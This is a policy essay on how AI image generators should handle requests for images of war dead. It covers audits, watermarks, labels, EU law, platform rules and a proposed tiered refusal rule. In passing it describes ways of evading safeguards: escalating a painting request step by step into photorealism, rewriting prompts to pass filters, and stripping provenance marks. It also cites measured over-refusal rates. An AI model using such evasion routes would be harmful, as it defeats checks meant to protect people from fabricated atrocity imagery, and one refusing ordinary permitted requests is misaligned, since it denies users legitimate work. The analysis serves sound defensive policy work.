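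In an outside audit, Makhortykh and Bareikytė tested how two other generators handled requests about a war. They sent the requests by hand in the first two weeks of March 2024 and describe their results as historical.

Combining 41 places, three situations and two parties gave 246 different requests for each generator. Midjourney generated images for all of them, even those about invented NATO attacks. Evidently, it either had no check that compared requests with what had happened in the war, or had one that did not lead to refusals.

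Kandinsky, the Russian generator, refused 49% of requests, or about 120. About a third of these were the 41 requests for a Russian attack. The researchers had also planned to include Ukraine as a party that attacked, occupied or liberated cities, but had to drop it because Kandinsky refused every prompt containing the word "Ukraine".

Russian censorship explains part of this pattern but not all of it. Makhortykh and Bareikytė were surprised that Kandinsky also blocked some requests for Russian "liberation", the Kremlin's word for the capture of Ukrainian cities. It answered some requests for Russian occupation, even though describing the capture that way may be illegal in Russia. A crude filter on certain words could produce these results. So could a cautious company's incomplete attempt to keep its generator away from the war altogether. A single round of requests can't show which explanation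 is right, because generators vary in what they produce.

None of the prompts in this audit asked for images of dead people, so it does not show how either system would have responded to a request for images of dead civilians. Kandinsky still produced a few images of dead people, all in response to prompts about Russian occupation. It was the only generator to do so, even though it had the stricter filter, which suggests that the filter screened the wording of prompts more than the finished images.

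Both generators usually left people out. Ruined buildings made up more than 70% of the elements the researchers recorded in Kandinsky's pictures, and most of its pictures showed the city from above, as if from a drone. The view from above was also the most common in Midjourney's pictures, though more than 30% were at street level. From high above a city, viewers see neither the killers nor the dead. Makhortykh and Bareikytė suggest that the many drone videos of the war may have influenced the generators through their training data. If so, training data can lead a generator to leave out the dead even without a rule against showing them.

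### Pictures from 2026

Three fakes from 2026, none of which showed a body, offer newer but patchier evidence about what current checks allow. The picture of a bloody backpack that Iran's embassy in Austria posted and the picture of military equipment at a school in Isfahan both carried marks of Google's AI. The picture of the staged flood in Gaza carried the watermark of OpenAI's software.

These cases show that pictures useful for wartime deception got through the checks of two large companies. They don't show how often this happens, because the public can't see the requests that the companies refused. They also don't show whether the checks failed. An embassy that asked for a bloodstained backpack may have broken no rule until it linked the picture to a real school, and the first known post of the staged flood carried an AI label.

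An outside researcher could learn more from paired requests that differ only in style or in the amount of blood. If a generator made an image of covered bodies in a named city but refused a bloody oil painting, it would be applying little more than a gore rule. OpenAI, however, forbids "unsolicited safety testing". That ban may deter people who look for dangerous weaknesses and publish them, and it could also discourage the kind of simple audit that revealed Kandinsky's one-sided refusals. OpenAI could avoid discouraging such audits by stating that researchers may send ordinary requests and publish which ones its system refuses.

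## Labels, watermarks and rules on sharing

A company that generates an image of war deaths can mark it so that other people can find out where it came from. If these marks reliably reached viewers, companies would have much less reason to refuse requests, because a picture that everyone knows is synthetic can hardly pass as evidence of a massacre.

### Three kinds of mark

A visible label is a word, logo or icon that viewers can read without any tool. The generator can print it on the picture, as Google's Gemini did on a fake image of military equipment at a school in Isfahan, or a social media platform can show it beside the post. Anyone can crop a logo out of a corner, and a platform's label is lost when someone saves the picture and posts it elsewhere.

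Provenance data is a record stored in the picture's file, usually in a format called C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which sets the standard. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) explains that the record can include the AI tool, the author and the editing history, and that it carries a cryptographic signature. If someone alters the record, it no longer matches the signature. But the record is easy to remove. A screenshot copies the picture without the data, and many platforms strip the data when a user uploads the file.

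An invisible watermark changes an image's pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can. The watermark often survives a screenshot, which copies the pixels but not the provenance data, although heavy editing can destroy it. The best-known example is Google's SynthID. OpenAI now adds both SynthID and C2PA data to images from its tools, while acknowledging that "there is no single solution to provenance". Viewers have to run a picture through a detector to check for the watermark, and a negative result doesn't show that the picture is real, because it may come from a generator that doesn't use that watermark.

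### What a watermark revealed about the captured pilot

In March 2026, fact-checkers at the news agency AFP examined the widely shared picture of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man. Gkogkou and Fitzpatrick report that the fact-checkers' tools detected SynthID, Google's invisible watermark, in the picture. The watermark showed that someone had used Google's AI on the picture, but not whether the AI had generated the scene or only edited an existing picture.

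The fact-checkers needed other evidence to answer that question, including a video of the scene and the blurry original. AI had probably only sharpened a real photograph.

The same detector gave the same result for a picture of a fire near Erbil airport, in which AI had made the fire much larger. It would presumably also give that result for a wholly invented massacre. This could help people deny a real killing. If a relative used AI to sharpen a blurred photograph of a real body, a detector would correctly find a watermark in the file, and a government could cite the result as proof that the death was fake.

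### Proving that real photographs are real

C2PA can also show that a photograph is authentic. A camera that supports the format signs the file when the photographer takes the picture, and compatible software records later edits. Erfan Kouchari could have pointed to such a record when people falsely claimed that his photographs of a strike in Tehran were made with AI. This approach works without the cooperation of people who make fakes.

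Signing photographs in the camera works better for professional photographers with suitable equipment than for the witnesses who record many killings. A witness's phone may not sign anything, and a messaging app may strip the signature before an investigator sees the file. If viewers came to expect signatures, they might dismiss genuine pictures that lack one. A record that named the author would be dangerous for someone who secretly filmed bodies in an Iranian morgue. A signature also proves only where a file came from. A propagandist could use a signing camera to photograph a synthetic image on a screen, or put a false caption on a signed photograph.

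### How often platforms label what they could

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed recent test of platforms. The researchers uploaded the outputs of ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of the uploads that carried standard provenance signals. They also commonly stripped those signals afterwards, so anyone who saved the file from the platform would probably get a copy without them.

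The researchers also collected 10,722 public posts, using keywords related to AI and to risks such as threats to elections and public security. Experts examined 500 of them. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the deepfakes the experts identified, and these deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample was not specifically about war, but it suggests that platforms fail to label most of the deceptive pictures that matter, even though their coverage has improved since earlier audits.

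### What labels do to belief

Labels reduce belief in false claims when people see them. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 people news posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, and asked whether the claims were true. Participants were less likely to believe false claims when the accompanying AI images were labeled.

But the labels also made participants more likely to believe false claims paired with human-made pictures, and less likely to believe true claims paired with labelled AI images. They seem to have treated a label about how a picture was made as evidence of whether the claim was true. In a war, this could help people who put false captions on real images, like those who passed off a 2011 video of soldiers' coffins as showing the first Americans killed in the Iran war. It could also make people doubt a real killing because someone had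 correctly labelled an illustration of it as AI-generated.

Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which labelling some AI content increased belief in misleading AI content that had no label. As platforms label more consistently, viewers have more reason to assume that an unlabelled picture is real, and a propagandist gains more by removing the label.

Labels may affect what people believe but little else. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a representative sample of British adults, half of whom saw an AI label on a text. The label lowered the text's perceived accuracy but had limited broader effects. No published experiment seems to have tested labels on pictures of war dead, and such pictures might upset or anger viewers even if they read the label.

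### Crediting AI edits on posts about the Iran war

A simple AI label doesn't show whether a picture is a sharpened photograph or an invented scene. In *Unspectacular Feed*, LeeYouk (2026) tested a more detailed alternative, a mock social media feed in which people who post pictures state how and why they used AI, attach the original, and outline the parts that AI changed. Viewers can read this record and blur the outlined parts. An automatic detector checks for undeclared AI use.

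LeeYouk recruited 15 creators and 15 viewers in the United States. Each creator played the editor of an online magazine and posted three pictures related to the conflict between Iran and the United States: an AI-generated airstrike, a radar site of uncertain origin, and a gravesite that a reporter said AI had enhanced. Each viewer looked at nine posts, three each with fully AI-generated, partly AI-generated and original pictures. The viewers then rated an example of each kind on five-point scales, with these average results.

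| Picture in the post | Credibility | Likelihood of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 1.53 | 1.33 |
| Partly AI-generated | 2.33 | 1.73 |
| No AI | 4.27 | 3.40 |

These differences don't measure the effect of the disclosures, because the pictures had different subjects and no comparison group saw them without disclosures. Viewers distinguished between whether the person posting was honest and whether the picture could be trusted. They were fairly comfortable with the disclosure on a fake picture of a world leader, at 3.53 out of 5, but gave the picture only 1.73 for authenticity. The gravesite picture scored 3.47 for authenticity, though one viewer trusted it less because the editing seemed "inauthentic and unnecessary".

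The creators' mistakes are more worrying because they had been told how AI was used and had no reason to lie. For the fully generated airstrike, only nine of the 15 described the technique as simulating a scene. Two called it visual enhancement, and one chose "audio cleanup" for a still picture. Six didn't outline any part of the image. A system that relies on users to describe their own edits will therefore contain errors even if everyone is honest.

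The detector was not a reliable substitute. In a test on 400 images, it caught 73% of the fully generated pictures but only 35% of the edited ones, and it wrongly flagged 4.5% of the real ones. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 45 of every 1,000 genuine war photographs.

A larger body of research suggests that a label's wording affects whether people share a post. LeeYouk summarises work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared labels saying how a picture was made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts. Labels that only said a picture was made with AI had little effect on whether people intended to engage with the posts, and warnings were better suited to discouraging sharing. Software can add an AI label by reading a watermark, but someone usually has to investigate the event before a platform can warn that a picture is misleading.

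### European and Chinese law

The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure of deep fakes, which it defines as AI-made or AI-altered content that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A picture of invented bodies outside a real railway station can therefore be a deep fake even if it shows no real person.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) go further, though they do not bind courts. They only require that the subject could plausibly exist, so an image of an anonymous ruined street would also count as a deep fake. The person using the AI need not intend to deceive anyone. But the Commission says that an AI-generated cartoon of an existing picture of a historical event is not a deep fake, so most paintings of a massacre would probably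 fall outside the definition.

Article 50 of the Act divides the duties between two groups.

- **Companies that provide generators** must put machine-readable marks on their output and make a means of detecting them available.
- **People and organisations that use generators professionally** must visibly disclose that a deep fake is AI-made. They can't rely on the hidden mark.

The second duty has a large gap because it doesn't apply to purely personal, non-professional use. The Commission's examples of such use include individuals who make deep fakes and spread them on social media. Someone who posts a deep fake of a massacre out of anger would therefore break no disclosure duty under the Act, unless they regularly earn money from such posts and so count as a professional.

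The duty is lighter for works that are evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. Their makers must still disclose the deep fake, but may do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for instance in a film's opening titles. If a work is both creative and informative, the ordinary duty applies. A feature film about a massacre would probably qualify for the lighter duty, but a documentary that reconstructs a real killing might not. If the Act had applied to Exhibit A-i, the Australian project based on refugees' testimony, its makers would probably have needed clearer labels.

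The Act also exempts standard editing from machine-readable marking. The Commission's examples include blurring faces, which helps protect prisoners and the dead, and "sharpening for enhanced clarity". Adding objects or substantially changing a face requires a mark, but AI sharpening can make such changes without the user noticing.

Both duties have applied since August 2, 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that a law amending the Act came into force on July 27. The amendment gave generators on the market before August 2 until December 2 to comply with the marking duty, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That grace period is now over. Deep fakes made before August 2 don't need labels retroactively. Fines can be up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever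 is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, helps companies comply. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, reports that the code calls for both signed metadata and an invisible watermark, and that only C2PA currently meets the code's description of the metadata. *Transparency of AI-generated content*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that it may be hard to decide who is liable if someone removes the marks and spreads the picture.

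Open-weight models are also a problem because a user who builds a system around one can leave out the marking step. The Commission says that free and open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50, but that the article doesn't cover people who release only a component, such as a model.

The Act does not make platforms responsible for labelling what others upload. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels on deceptive synthetic content as one possible measure. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that China's rules set labelling duties for platforms as well as AI providers. China's approach makes more sense for war-death images, because the platform is often the last company able to add a label before viewers see the picture. But it depends on platforms recognising synthetic images, and a state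 that controls the press could use a false "AI-generated" label to discredit genuine evidence.

### What platforms required for war footage

On March 3, 2026, X announced its first rule requiring any disclosure of AI content, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*. Creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without disclosing it lose their share of X's revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. Free Press Journal's *Crackdown On Fake War Footage* (2026) reports that X finds violations through Community Notes or AI metadata. 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI-generated war footage* (2026) notes that accounts can still share such videos.

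The rule weakens the financial motive for posting fakes, but does little to deter governments and partisans who don't need the money. As announced, it also covers only videos, so it doesn't apply to still images like the synthetic picture of the Minab school funeral that appeared on X the same day.

TikTok and YouTube require users to disclose realistic AI-generated content or meaningful alterations. Both platforms also label the output of their own AI tools. These general rules apply to war footage too. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, requires users to disclose realistic synthetic video and audio. For still images, it relies on the generator's metadata to apply an "AI Info" label automatically.

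Meta also has two stronger labels, "High Risk" and "High Risk AI", for altered or synthetic media that could seriously mislead the public on an important matter. Only its in-house policy staff can apply them. Meta removes misinformation only in narrower cases, mainly when it is likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm.

### The Oversight Board's decision on Haifa

The Oversight Board, a body that Meta set up to review its content decisions, examined these rules in a case from the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. On June 15, a Facebook page run from the Philippines and posing as a news source posted an AI-generated video of wrecked buildings with the words "Live now" and the name of Haifa, an Israeli city. The video received more than 700,000 views. Six users reported it, but nobody at Meta reviewed it, and outside fact-checkers never reached it in their queue.

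Meta left the video up without a label. The Oversight Board's decision *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* found that the video should have carried the "High Risk AI" label (SiliconANGLE, March 10, 2026). Missiles were falling on Haifa, civilians needed accurate information, and the page presented the scene as live news.

The Board did not think Meta had to remove the video. It applied the test in human rights law that a restriction on expression must have a legitimate aim and be no more intrusive than necessary. The Board did not consider preventing people from being misled a sufficient aim by itself. It thought the video probably distressed people but was unlikely to cause violence, so a label was enough. Some members disagreed and wanted Meta to reduce the video's reach as well.

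The same reasoning could lead to a different result for a fabricated atrocity image. The Board relied partly on finding no sign that the false pictures of damage had led to violence between communities in Israel. A fake picture of murdered children that blamed a neighbouring community could be much more dangerous. The Board also warned that synthetic depictions of war crimes could reduce confidence in the law of war.

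Meta investigated three accounts linked to the page only after the Board asked questions. It then disabled them for reasons such as misrepresenting their identity and abusing engagement, which also removed the video. The Board recommended that Meta show C2PA data clearly, add invisible watermarks to its own tools' output and use the high-risk labels far more often. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on an individual post but can reject such recommendations, as WITNESS explains.

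### Whether marking can replace refusal

Labels and watermarks work best when users don't want to deceive anyone. A teacher has no reason to remove the watermark from a generated picture of Stalingrad, and if a pupil later posts the picture, the watermark may help someone identify it as AI-generated. This makes it safer for a company to allow such requests.

Labels and watermarks are much less useful against someone who wants a fake photograph of civilians killed last night. That person has a strong reason to remove the label, and platforms often fail to show a label even when the signals are intact. If a watermark survives, it mostly helps fact-checkers after the picture has spread. For example, OpenAI's watermark helped expose the image of a staged flood in Gaza but did not stop someone from reposting it as genuine.

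A label also does not help a real person whom the picture degrades. A faked picture of a named prisoner's corpse would still hurt his family even with "AI-generated" printed across it.

A better argument for marking is that refusals may push propagandists towards open-weight models, whose pictures often have no watermark for fact-checkers to find. Some determined propagandists will switch. But the pictures of the bloody backpack, the Isfahan school and the staged flood all carried marks from Google's or OpenAI's tools, although unmarked alternatives already existed. Marked fakes are easier to trace, so these cases may not be typical, but they suggest that many people use whatever tool is convenient. Refusing these people could prevent a picture that a watermark would only help expose later. Companies should therefore mark every picture their tools make, but a mark does not justify making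 a photorealistic picture of the dead in a current war.

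## A rule for each kind of request

A company that marks every picture its generator makes still has to decide which war-death images to make. It can draw on the law of war, newsroom practice and the record of propaganda. The Geneva Conventions protect recognisable prisoners from public exposure, and the ICRC extends that protection to the dead in enemy hands. Editors justify publishing a terrible photograph because it is true, a reason that doesn't apply to a synthetic image. Propagandists have deceived people with pictures that show little or no blood, so the rule can't depend on how gory an image is.

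The closest published proposal is a set of guidelines from the human rights organisation WITNESS, in which anlen and Vazquez Llorente (2023) advise activists not to generate people and events "where real-life footage exists and it can be obtained". They accept artistic pictures based on testimony if the maker discloses the use of AI. The guidelines are for organisations that choose their own pictures, whereas a company has to answer requests from strangers. No published proposal seems to rank the factors for war-death images, so the ranking and the rule that follow are untested inferences.

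### What each factor justifies

A company's image generator should refuse to invent death, wounds or humiliation for anyone viewers could recognise, even if nothing else in the request is a problem. This includes cartoons, because they still insult the family. anlen and Vazquez Llorente think that a lifelike picture of a dead person may repeat the harm that person suffered, and they would require strict consent from relatives or the community. A company can't establish who the relatives are, so its rule has to be stricter. The rule will occasionally turn away a mother who wants a painting of her son's death, though the generator can offer her a portrait of him alive. The generator can still depict people nobody living remembers, so it could paint Nelson's death at Trafalgar. The rule should also make an exception for obvious satire of people in power.

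Evident intent to deceive is also enough by itself to justify refusal, as when a user asks for a picture that people will take for last night's air strike. A stated good purpose shouldn't count in favor of making the image, because the company can't check it.

An image generator is justified in refusing to make a photorealistic picture that could pass as a record of a current or recent war. Photorealism alone isn't enough reason to refuse, because medics learning to treat wounds need it. During or soon after a war, families may be looking for missing people, investigators may be collecting evidence, and a false accusation can provoke revenge. Fakes are also hard to check at such times. According to a WITNESS analysis that the Oversight Board cited, internet blackouts during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran left gaps in information that misleading AI-generated media could quickly fill.

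"Recent" needs a fixed meaning, because users can't follow a rule whose limits they have to guess. Fifty years from the end of the fighting is somewhat arbitrary but reasonable, because war crimes suspects and the relatives of missing people can still be alive then. *Audiovisual Generative AI and Conflict Resolution* (Vazquez Llorente, Gildea and anlen, 2024) describes a 2023 art project about children whom Argentina's dictatorship abducted in the 1970s. The artist used Midjourney to combine pictures of their parents and show how the children might look as adults.

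A named or recognisable place is never enough on its own to justify a refusal. If it were, a generator could not make anything like *Guernica*. But a place does make a false claim more specific, and it can settle a doubtful case. A photorealistic picture of bodies in an empty desert could be from any decade, but naming a besieged city ties the picture to that siege.

Gore justifies age limits and warnings. But it has little bearing on whether a picture deceives, so an image generator shouldn't make a fake news photograph just because the user asks for the bodies to be covered.

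A lasting mark that identifies an image as AI-generated can make some requests acceptable. Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) recommends that builders of image generators add such marks, but calls making them last "an open challenge". A company can rely on a mark for an image in a lesson about 1942, because few people would want to remove it, but not for an image of a current war.

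### The rule

Applied in order, these steps give an answer to most requests.

1. Refuse if the request shows an intention to deceive.
2. Refuse, in any style, to invent death, injury or humiliation for a recognisable real person, apart from the exceptions for distant history and satire. Allow edits that hide who the person is.
3. Refuse a photorealistic picture that could pass as a record of deaths in a war of the past fifty years. Offer a drawing or painting.
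4. For an older war that people photographed, make a photorealistic picture only with a label printed inside it and with hidden marks.
5. Make everything else, with hidden marks and the usual age limits on gore.

Steps 3 and 4 depend more on the finished picture than on the words of the request. A close-up of a wound against a plain background, for a medical course, reaches step 5. A photorealistic corpse in a modern street stops at step 3 even if the user has named no war. A picture of the dead at Hastings in 1066 can be as realistic as the user likes, because photography did not exist then.

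### Answers to the six requests

**Request A** is for a news-style photograph of dead civilians in a named city in a current war. The company should refuse it and offer to draw or paint the scene instead. It should not quietly generate a milder photograph, as OpenAI's system often seems to do, because that would be just as false. Removing the bodies doesn't solve the problem either, since the fake video from Haifa that the Oversight Board reviewed showed only wrecked buildings. A drawing of the aftermath without bodies is a good alternative.

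People who want the world to notice a real killing can fairly object to this refusal, since their picture would show something that happened. But a fake of a real event can discredit the evidence for it, as the AI-generated image of bloody streets in Tehran threatened to do. Politicians also share fakes of real events. In the 2025 war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. According to the Oversight Board, forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, although an attack on the prison did take place. Researchers who build detectors or study propaganda have a better case for an exception, because they need convincing fakes. A company could supply these through vetted accounts.

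**Request B** is for a photorealistic scene of the dead at Stalingrad for a school lesson. The teacher can have a drawing or painting without special conditions. A photorealistic version should carry a printed label and hidden marks, without added grain or scratches that imitate a wartime photograph. The generator should also tell the teacher that real photographs exist.

This is the least certain of the six answers. The WITNESS guidelines would rule out the photorealistic version because real footage exists. In a submission to the United Nations human rights office, WITNESS (2025) also warns that AI can distort or replace critical records, and that major documentary projects have already damaged archives with synthetic enhancements. Anyone can also crop out a printed label. The case for allowing the picture is that few people have a reason to pass off an invented corpse from Stalingrad as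 real, and the label will stay on the picture in the classroom. That argument fails for the Holocaust because content farms and deniers both have a motive. A company should refuse photorealistic pictures of invented Holocaust victims even though the camps closed more than fifty years ago.

**Request C** is for a storyboard of a massacre in a real town. If the director accepts drawn frames, the generator can show the actual square and every body in it. If the director wants photorealistic frames, the answer depends on the date of the massacre. One from 1942 falls under the same conditions as the Stalingrad lesson. For a recent one, the generator can offer a photorealistic view of an invented town with nobody in it, and the director can sketch the figures on top.

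Film-makers could fairly object that cinema has staged realistic massacres for a century. A studio might also get a contractual exemption that a student director would not. The company can reduce this unfairness by letting individuals apply for vetted access with a script and a named production. Some unfairness would remain, because checking applications takes time and someone with a week to finish a student film may give up.

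**Request D** is for a reconstruction of an unrecorded killing from survivors' testimony. The company should make it as a drawing that shows the place and the death. anlen and Vazquez Llorente accept such pictures if the maker states they are artistic expression and not a word-for-word record. They also ask whether the maker can show viewers where the known facts end. A drawing can do this by leaving a killer's face blank if the witness never saw it, whereas a photorealistic picture needs a face. The generator could also suggest printing the testimony beside the drawing so readers can compare the two.

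The guidelines oppose AI editing testimony on its own. This matters because some generators rewrite a request before drawing it. In *OVERT*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite harmless requests so that safety filters would accept them. The new wording kept the original meaning in 66% of requests about sexual content and 44% of those about illegal activities. They did not measure this for violence, but the danger is similar. If a system softens "they shot him in the doorway" to "a man lies near a doorway", it removes the crime. The user should see any new wording and be able to reject it.

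A survivor may still want a photorealistic picture, and it is uncomfortable for a company to overrule her on how her own story should look. Photorealistic pictures also seem to have helped Exhibit A-i get press coverage. But the survivor still decides everything the drawing depicts, and people who deny the killing could expose a photorealistic picture as fake.

**Request E** begins with a photograph of a real soldier who is dead or a prisoner, and the answer depends on the edit. The company should refuse to add wounds, a humiliating pose or a friendly scene with his captors. It should also refuse to sharpen a blurred face or body, because the generator would invent the missing detail. Vazquez Llorente and colleagues report a related misuse, in which TikTok users made fake videos of people killed by Hamas from real pictures of them.

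The company should, however, allow users to blur or cover the soldier's face. The WITNESS guidelines recommend considering whether someone could reverse a mask and reveal the person, so a solid block is safer than a light blur. Refusing to add wounds to photographs of soldiers will sometimes obstruct innocent work. A make-up artist might upload a photograph of an actor in uniform, with his consent, to plan a head wound, and the system cannot verify that he is an actor. It can offer the same wound on an invented face against a plain background instead.

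**Request F** is the scene from request A as a painting. The company should make it, because a painting can't pass as evidence, and that risk is the reason for refusing request A. Pixel Envy's *Adobe Stock Contains Generative Images of War and Horror* argues that a stock photo library has no need for even a computer-made watercolour of a real event. That may be true of a library that sells pictures to publishers, but people who use a generator are often making something for themselves, and a painting of a massacre is an old and legitimate form of protest. A painting can still be one-sided or hateful, or accuse an army of something it never did, and the company must handle the worst cases under its rules on hatred and incitement.

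A user could get around that refusal by asking for the painting first and adding "natural light" and "a camera lens" later, with no single request that looks alarming. Newer tools could make this easier. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) describes a feature called Sketch, which turns a rough drawing into a complete image, and promises more consistent results across a series of edits. The generator therefore has to check each new picture against the rule, however the user arrived at it.

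### Two simpler policies

A company could refuse every realistic picture of war dead, whatever the date or purpose. Its image generator would then only have to recognise whether a picture is realistic and shows a corpse, and nobody would argue about which wars count as recent. If tests showed that the generator couldn't tell a street in 1942 from a street in 2026, the company should probably choose this policy.

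The drawback of this rule is that it refuses medics, history teachers and people making films about older wars. Experience with broad filters suggests it would also block many others it wasn't meant to stop. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested five image systems with harmless requests that sounded dangerous and with harmful versions of them. Systems that handled the harmful requests more safely also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones (the rank correlation was 0.898, where 1 is a perfect match). These were the refusal rates for violence.

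| System | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 97% | 86.5% |
| DALL-E 3, in ChatGPT | 69% | 34% |
| Imagen 3 | 60% | 32.5% |
| DALL-E 3, for developers | 53.5% | 15% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The systems are now old, and ordinary users would have met fewer refusals because the researchers chose harmless requests that were likely to trigger a filter. Still, FLUX1.1 Pro shows what can happen if a company minimises only one kind of mistake. The two DALL-E rows suggest that companies have some choice, because the researchers suspected that both versions used the same filters with different settings.

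The stock library Adobe Stock restricts the words attached to AI-generated pictures. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Generative AI Adobe stock images depicting the Israel and Palestine conflict* records that in 2023 the library was selling such pictures with titles like "Wounded Israeli woman clings to military man, begging for help". After criticism, Adobe (2024) banned contributors from giving AI-generated pictures titles that imply a newsworthy event. Adobe's *Generative AI content guidelines*, updated in June 2026, apply the ban to prompts and keywords as well. The ban covers fake news pictures that show no bodies, which a ban on images of war dead would miss. But it doesn't stop a buyer from downloading an untitled picture of a grieving woman and adding any words he likes.

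The opposite policy is to allow everything as long as the company marks it. Partnership on AI's framework comes closest among the published proposals. It relies heavily on disclosure and treats depicting events that never occurred as a technique that people can use well or badly, but it also asks companies to limit harmful uses. Supporters of the policy could also cite the Oversight Board, which preferred labeling the Haifa video to removing it.

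The Board was considering whether to remove something a person had already published. Refusing to generate a picture removes nothing, and under the rule above the user can still publish the accusation in words, with a drawing or with real photographs. The stronger argument against relying on marks is that they do too little to help viewers reject false claims, even when viewers see them. In the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, participants correctly rejected 82.1% of false claims with unlabelled AI images and 84.9% of those with labelled ones. Participants rejected most of the claims even without labels, which left limited room for improvement, but a gain of less than three percentage points is a weak basis for allowing pictures of invented massacres.

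A clear warning does more, though it leaves some of the damage. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake in which a local official admitted taking a bribe. Participants then rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty). In the second of three experiments, with 275 people, the average ratings were:

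- 2.14 for those who saw the deepfake without a warning
- 0.62 for those who first read that this video was a deepfake
- −0.29 for a comparison group that saw a video in which noise drowned out the confession.

By a rough calculation, more than a third of the deepfake's effect persisted despite the warning. Even some people who believed the warning relied on the confession. But the official was fictional, and the researchers could not rule out that participants treated the video as part of the story they were supposed to judge. A picture of bodies also contains no confession, so a warning might reduce its effect by more or less than it did in this study.

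Adobe Stock applied the same policy. It labelled its AI-generated war pictures when it sold them, but a handful of small publications then ran them without a label, according to PetaPixel's *Adobe Stock is Selling AI-Generated Images of the Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023). The buyers may have been careless rather than dishonest, which is more worrying because carelessness is common.

### What mistakes would cost

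No company has published how many people ask for images of war dead or how many of them intend to deceive, so any estimate of a check's effects depends on assumptions. OpenAI counts more than 3 billion images a week. If each image comes from one request and 1 request in 100,000 asks for war dead, that makes about 30,000 such requests a week. We also assume that 5% of these, or 1,500, are deceptive, and that a check catches 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly blocks 10% of the rest.

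The check then stops 1,350 deceptive requests and lets 150 through. It also refuses 2,850 honest ones, about two for every deceptive request it stops. The share of requests that are deceptive is the least certain assumption, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Share of requests that are deceptive | Deceptive requests stopped | Honest requests refused | Honest refusals per deceptive request stopped |
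|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 270 | 2,970 | 11 |
| 5% | 1,350 | 2,850 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 5,400 | 2,400 | 0.4 |

The share probably rises in the first days of a war, when demand for fakes is highest, and falls in quiet months, when most requests come from students and artists. This is another reason to be stricter about current wars than about old ones.

The error rates in this example may be too low. If 5% of requests were deceptive, a check with the error rates that Cheng and colleagues measured for the developers' version of DALL-E 3 would stop about 800 deceptive requests and refuse about 4,300 honest ones. A check with the rates they measured for FLUX1.1 Pro would stop about 1,450 and refuse about 24,700. Newer checks are presumably better, but OpenAI's published tests don't measure wrongful blocks.

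A check that catches 90% of requests will catch fewer than 90% of people who keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, someone who tried ten wordings would have about a 65% chance of getting a picture. The chance would be lower in practice because the attempts would resemble each other, but the estimate still suggests that a company should look at repeated attempts from one account as well as single requests.

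Some refusals also do more harm than others, which a simple count ignores. If two-thirds of the 2,850 honest users were content with a drawing, only 950 would leave with nothing useful. That is the main practical argument for always offering an alternative. The deceptive pictures vary too. Most of the 1,350 that were stopped would never have found an audience, while one of the 150 that got through might reach millions. Whether the check is worthwhile therefore depends on how much harm a typical fake does, which nobody has measured. Under the middle set of assumptions, it is worthwhile if stopping one deceptive request does more good than refusing two honest users does harm. That seems likely for photorealistic pictures from a current war, where most honest users can accept a drawing, but unlikely for paintings, which deceive few people and have no obvious substitute.

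### Captions that come later

A user can leave the city out of the prompt, get a picture of bodies in an anonymous street and add "Gaza", "Kharkiv" or "Khartoum" when posting it. This defeats a rule based on place names. It is less of a problem for a rule against finished pictures that could pass as a record of a recent war, because the picture of the anonymous street could pass as one even without a place name.

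Some pictures will still get through and be given false captions. Someone could present a photorealistic wound from a medical course as an injury from last night's bombing, or edit the dragon out of a fantasy film scene and present the result as real. WITNESS's *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes* (2023) recommends that platforms and messaging apps support easy reverse image search and other ways of adding context to miscaptioned pictures. This helps only if someone has already posted the picture with an honest description. If the picture first appears with the false caption, viewers would need a watermark and a public tool that reads it.

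The rule also refuses some honest people because of what a stranger might write about the image. A novelist who wants a realistic image of an invented city after an invented battle will get a drawing instead if the city looks modern. The best argument for accepting this loss is that the novelist can still describe or paint the scene, whereas a family that recognises its street in a false picture can't undo having seen it.

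### Open-weight models will make the pictures anyway

This is largely true for a determined and skilled propagandist. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, the open-weight model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large refused only 1.5% of harmful violent requests, even with an optional safety checker switched on.

Refusals may still be useful, since several fakes from 2026 came from Google's or OpenAI's tools. Suppose half of the people the check stops get their picture elsewhere. In the middle example, the refusals would then prevent 675 deceptive pictures a week instead of 1,350, and the company would refuse about four honest users for each picture it prevented. That weakens the case for refusal but doesn't defeat it. If nine in ten went elsewhere, the company would refuse about 21 honest users for each picture it prevented, and would have to reconsider. Nobody seems to have published the actual share,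 or a breakdown of which tools made the best-known war fakes.

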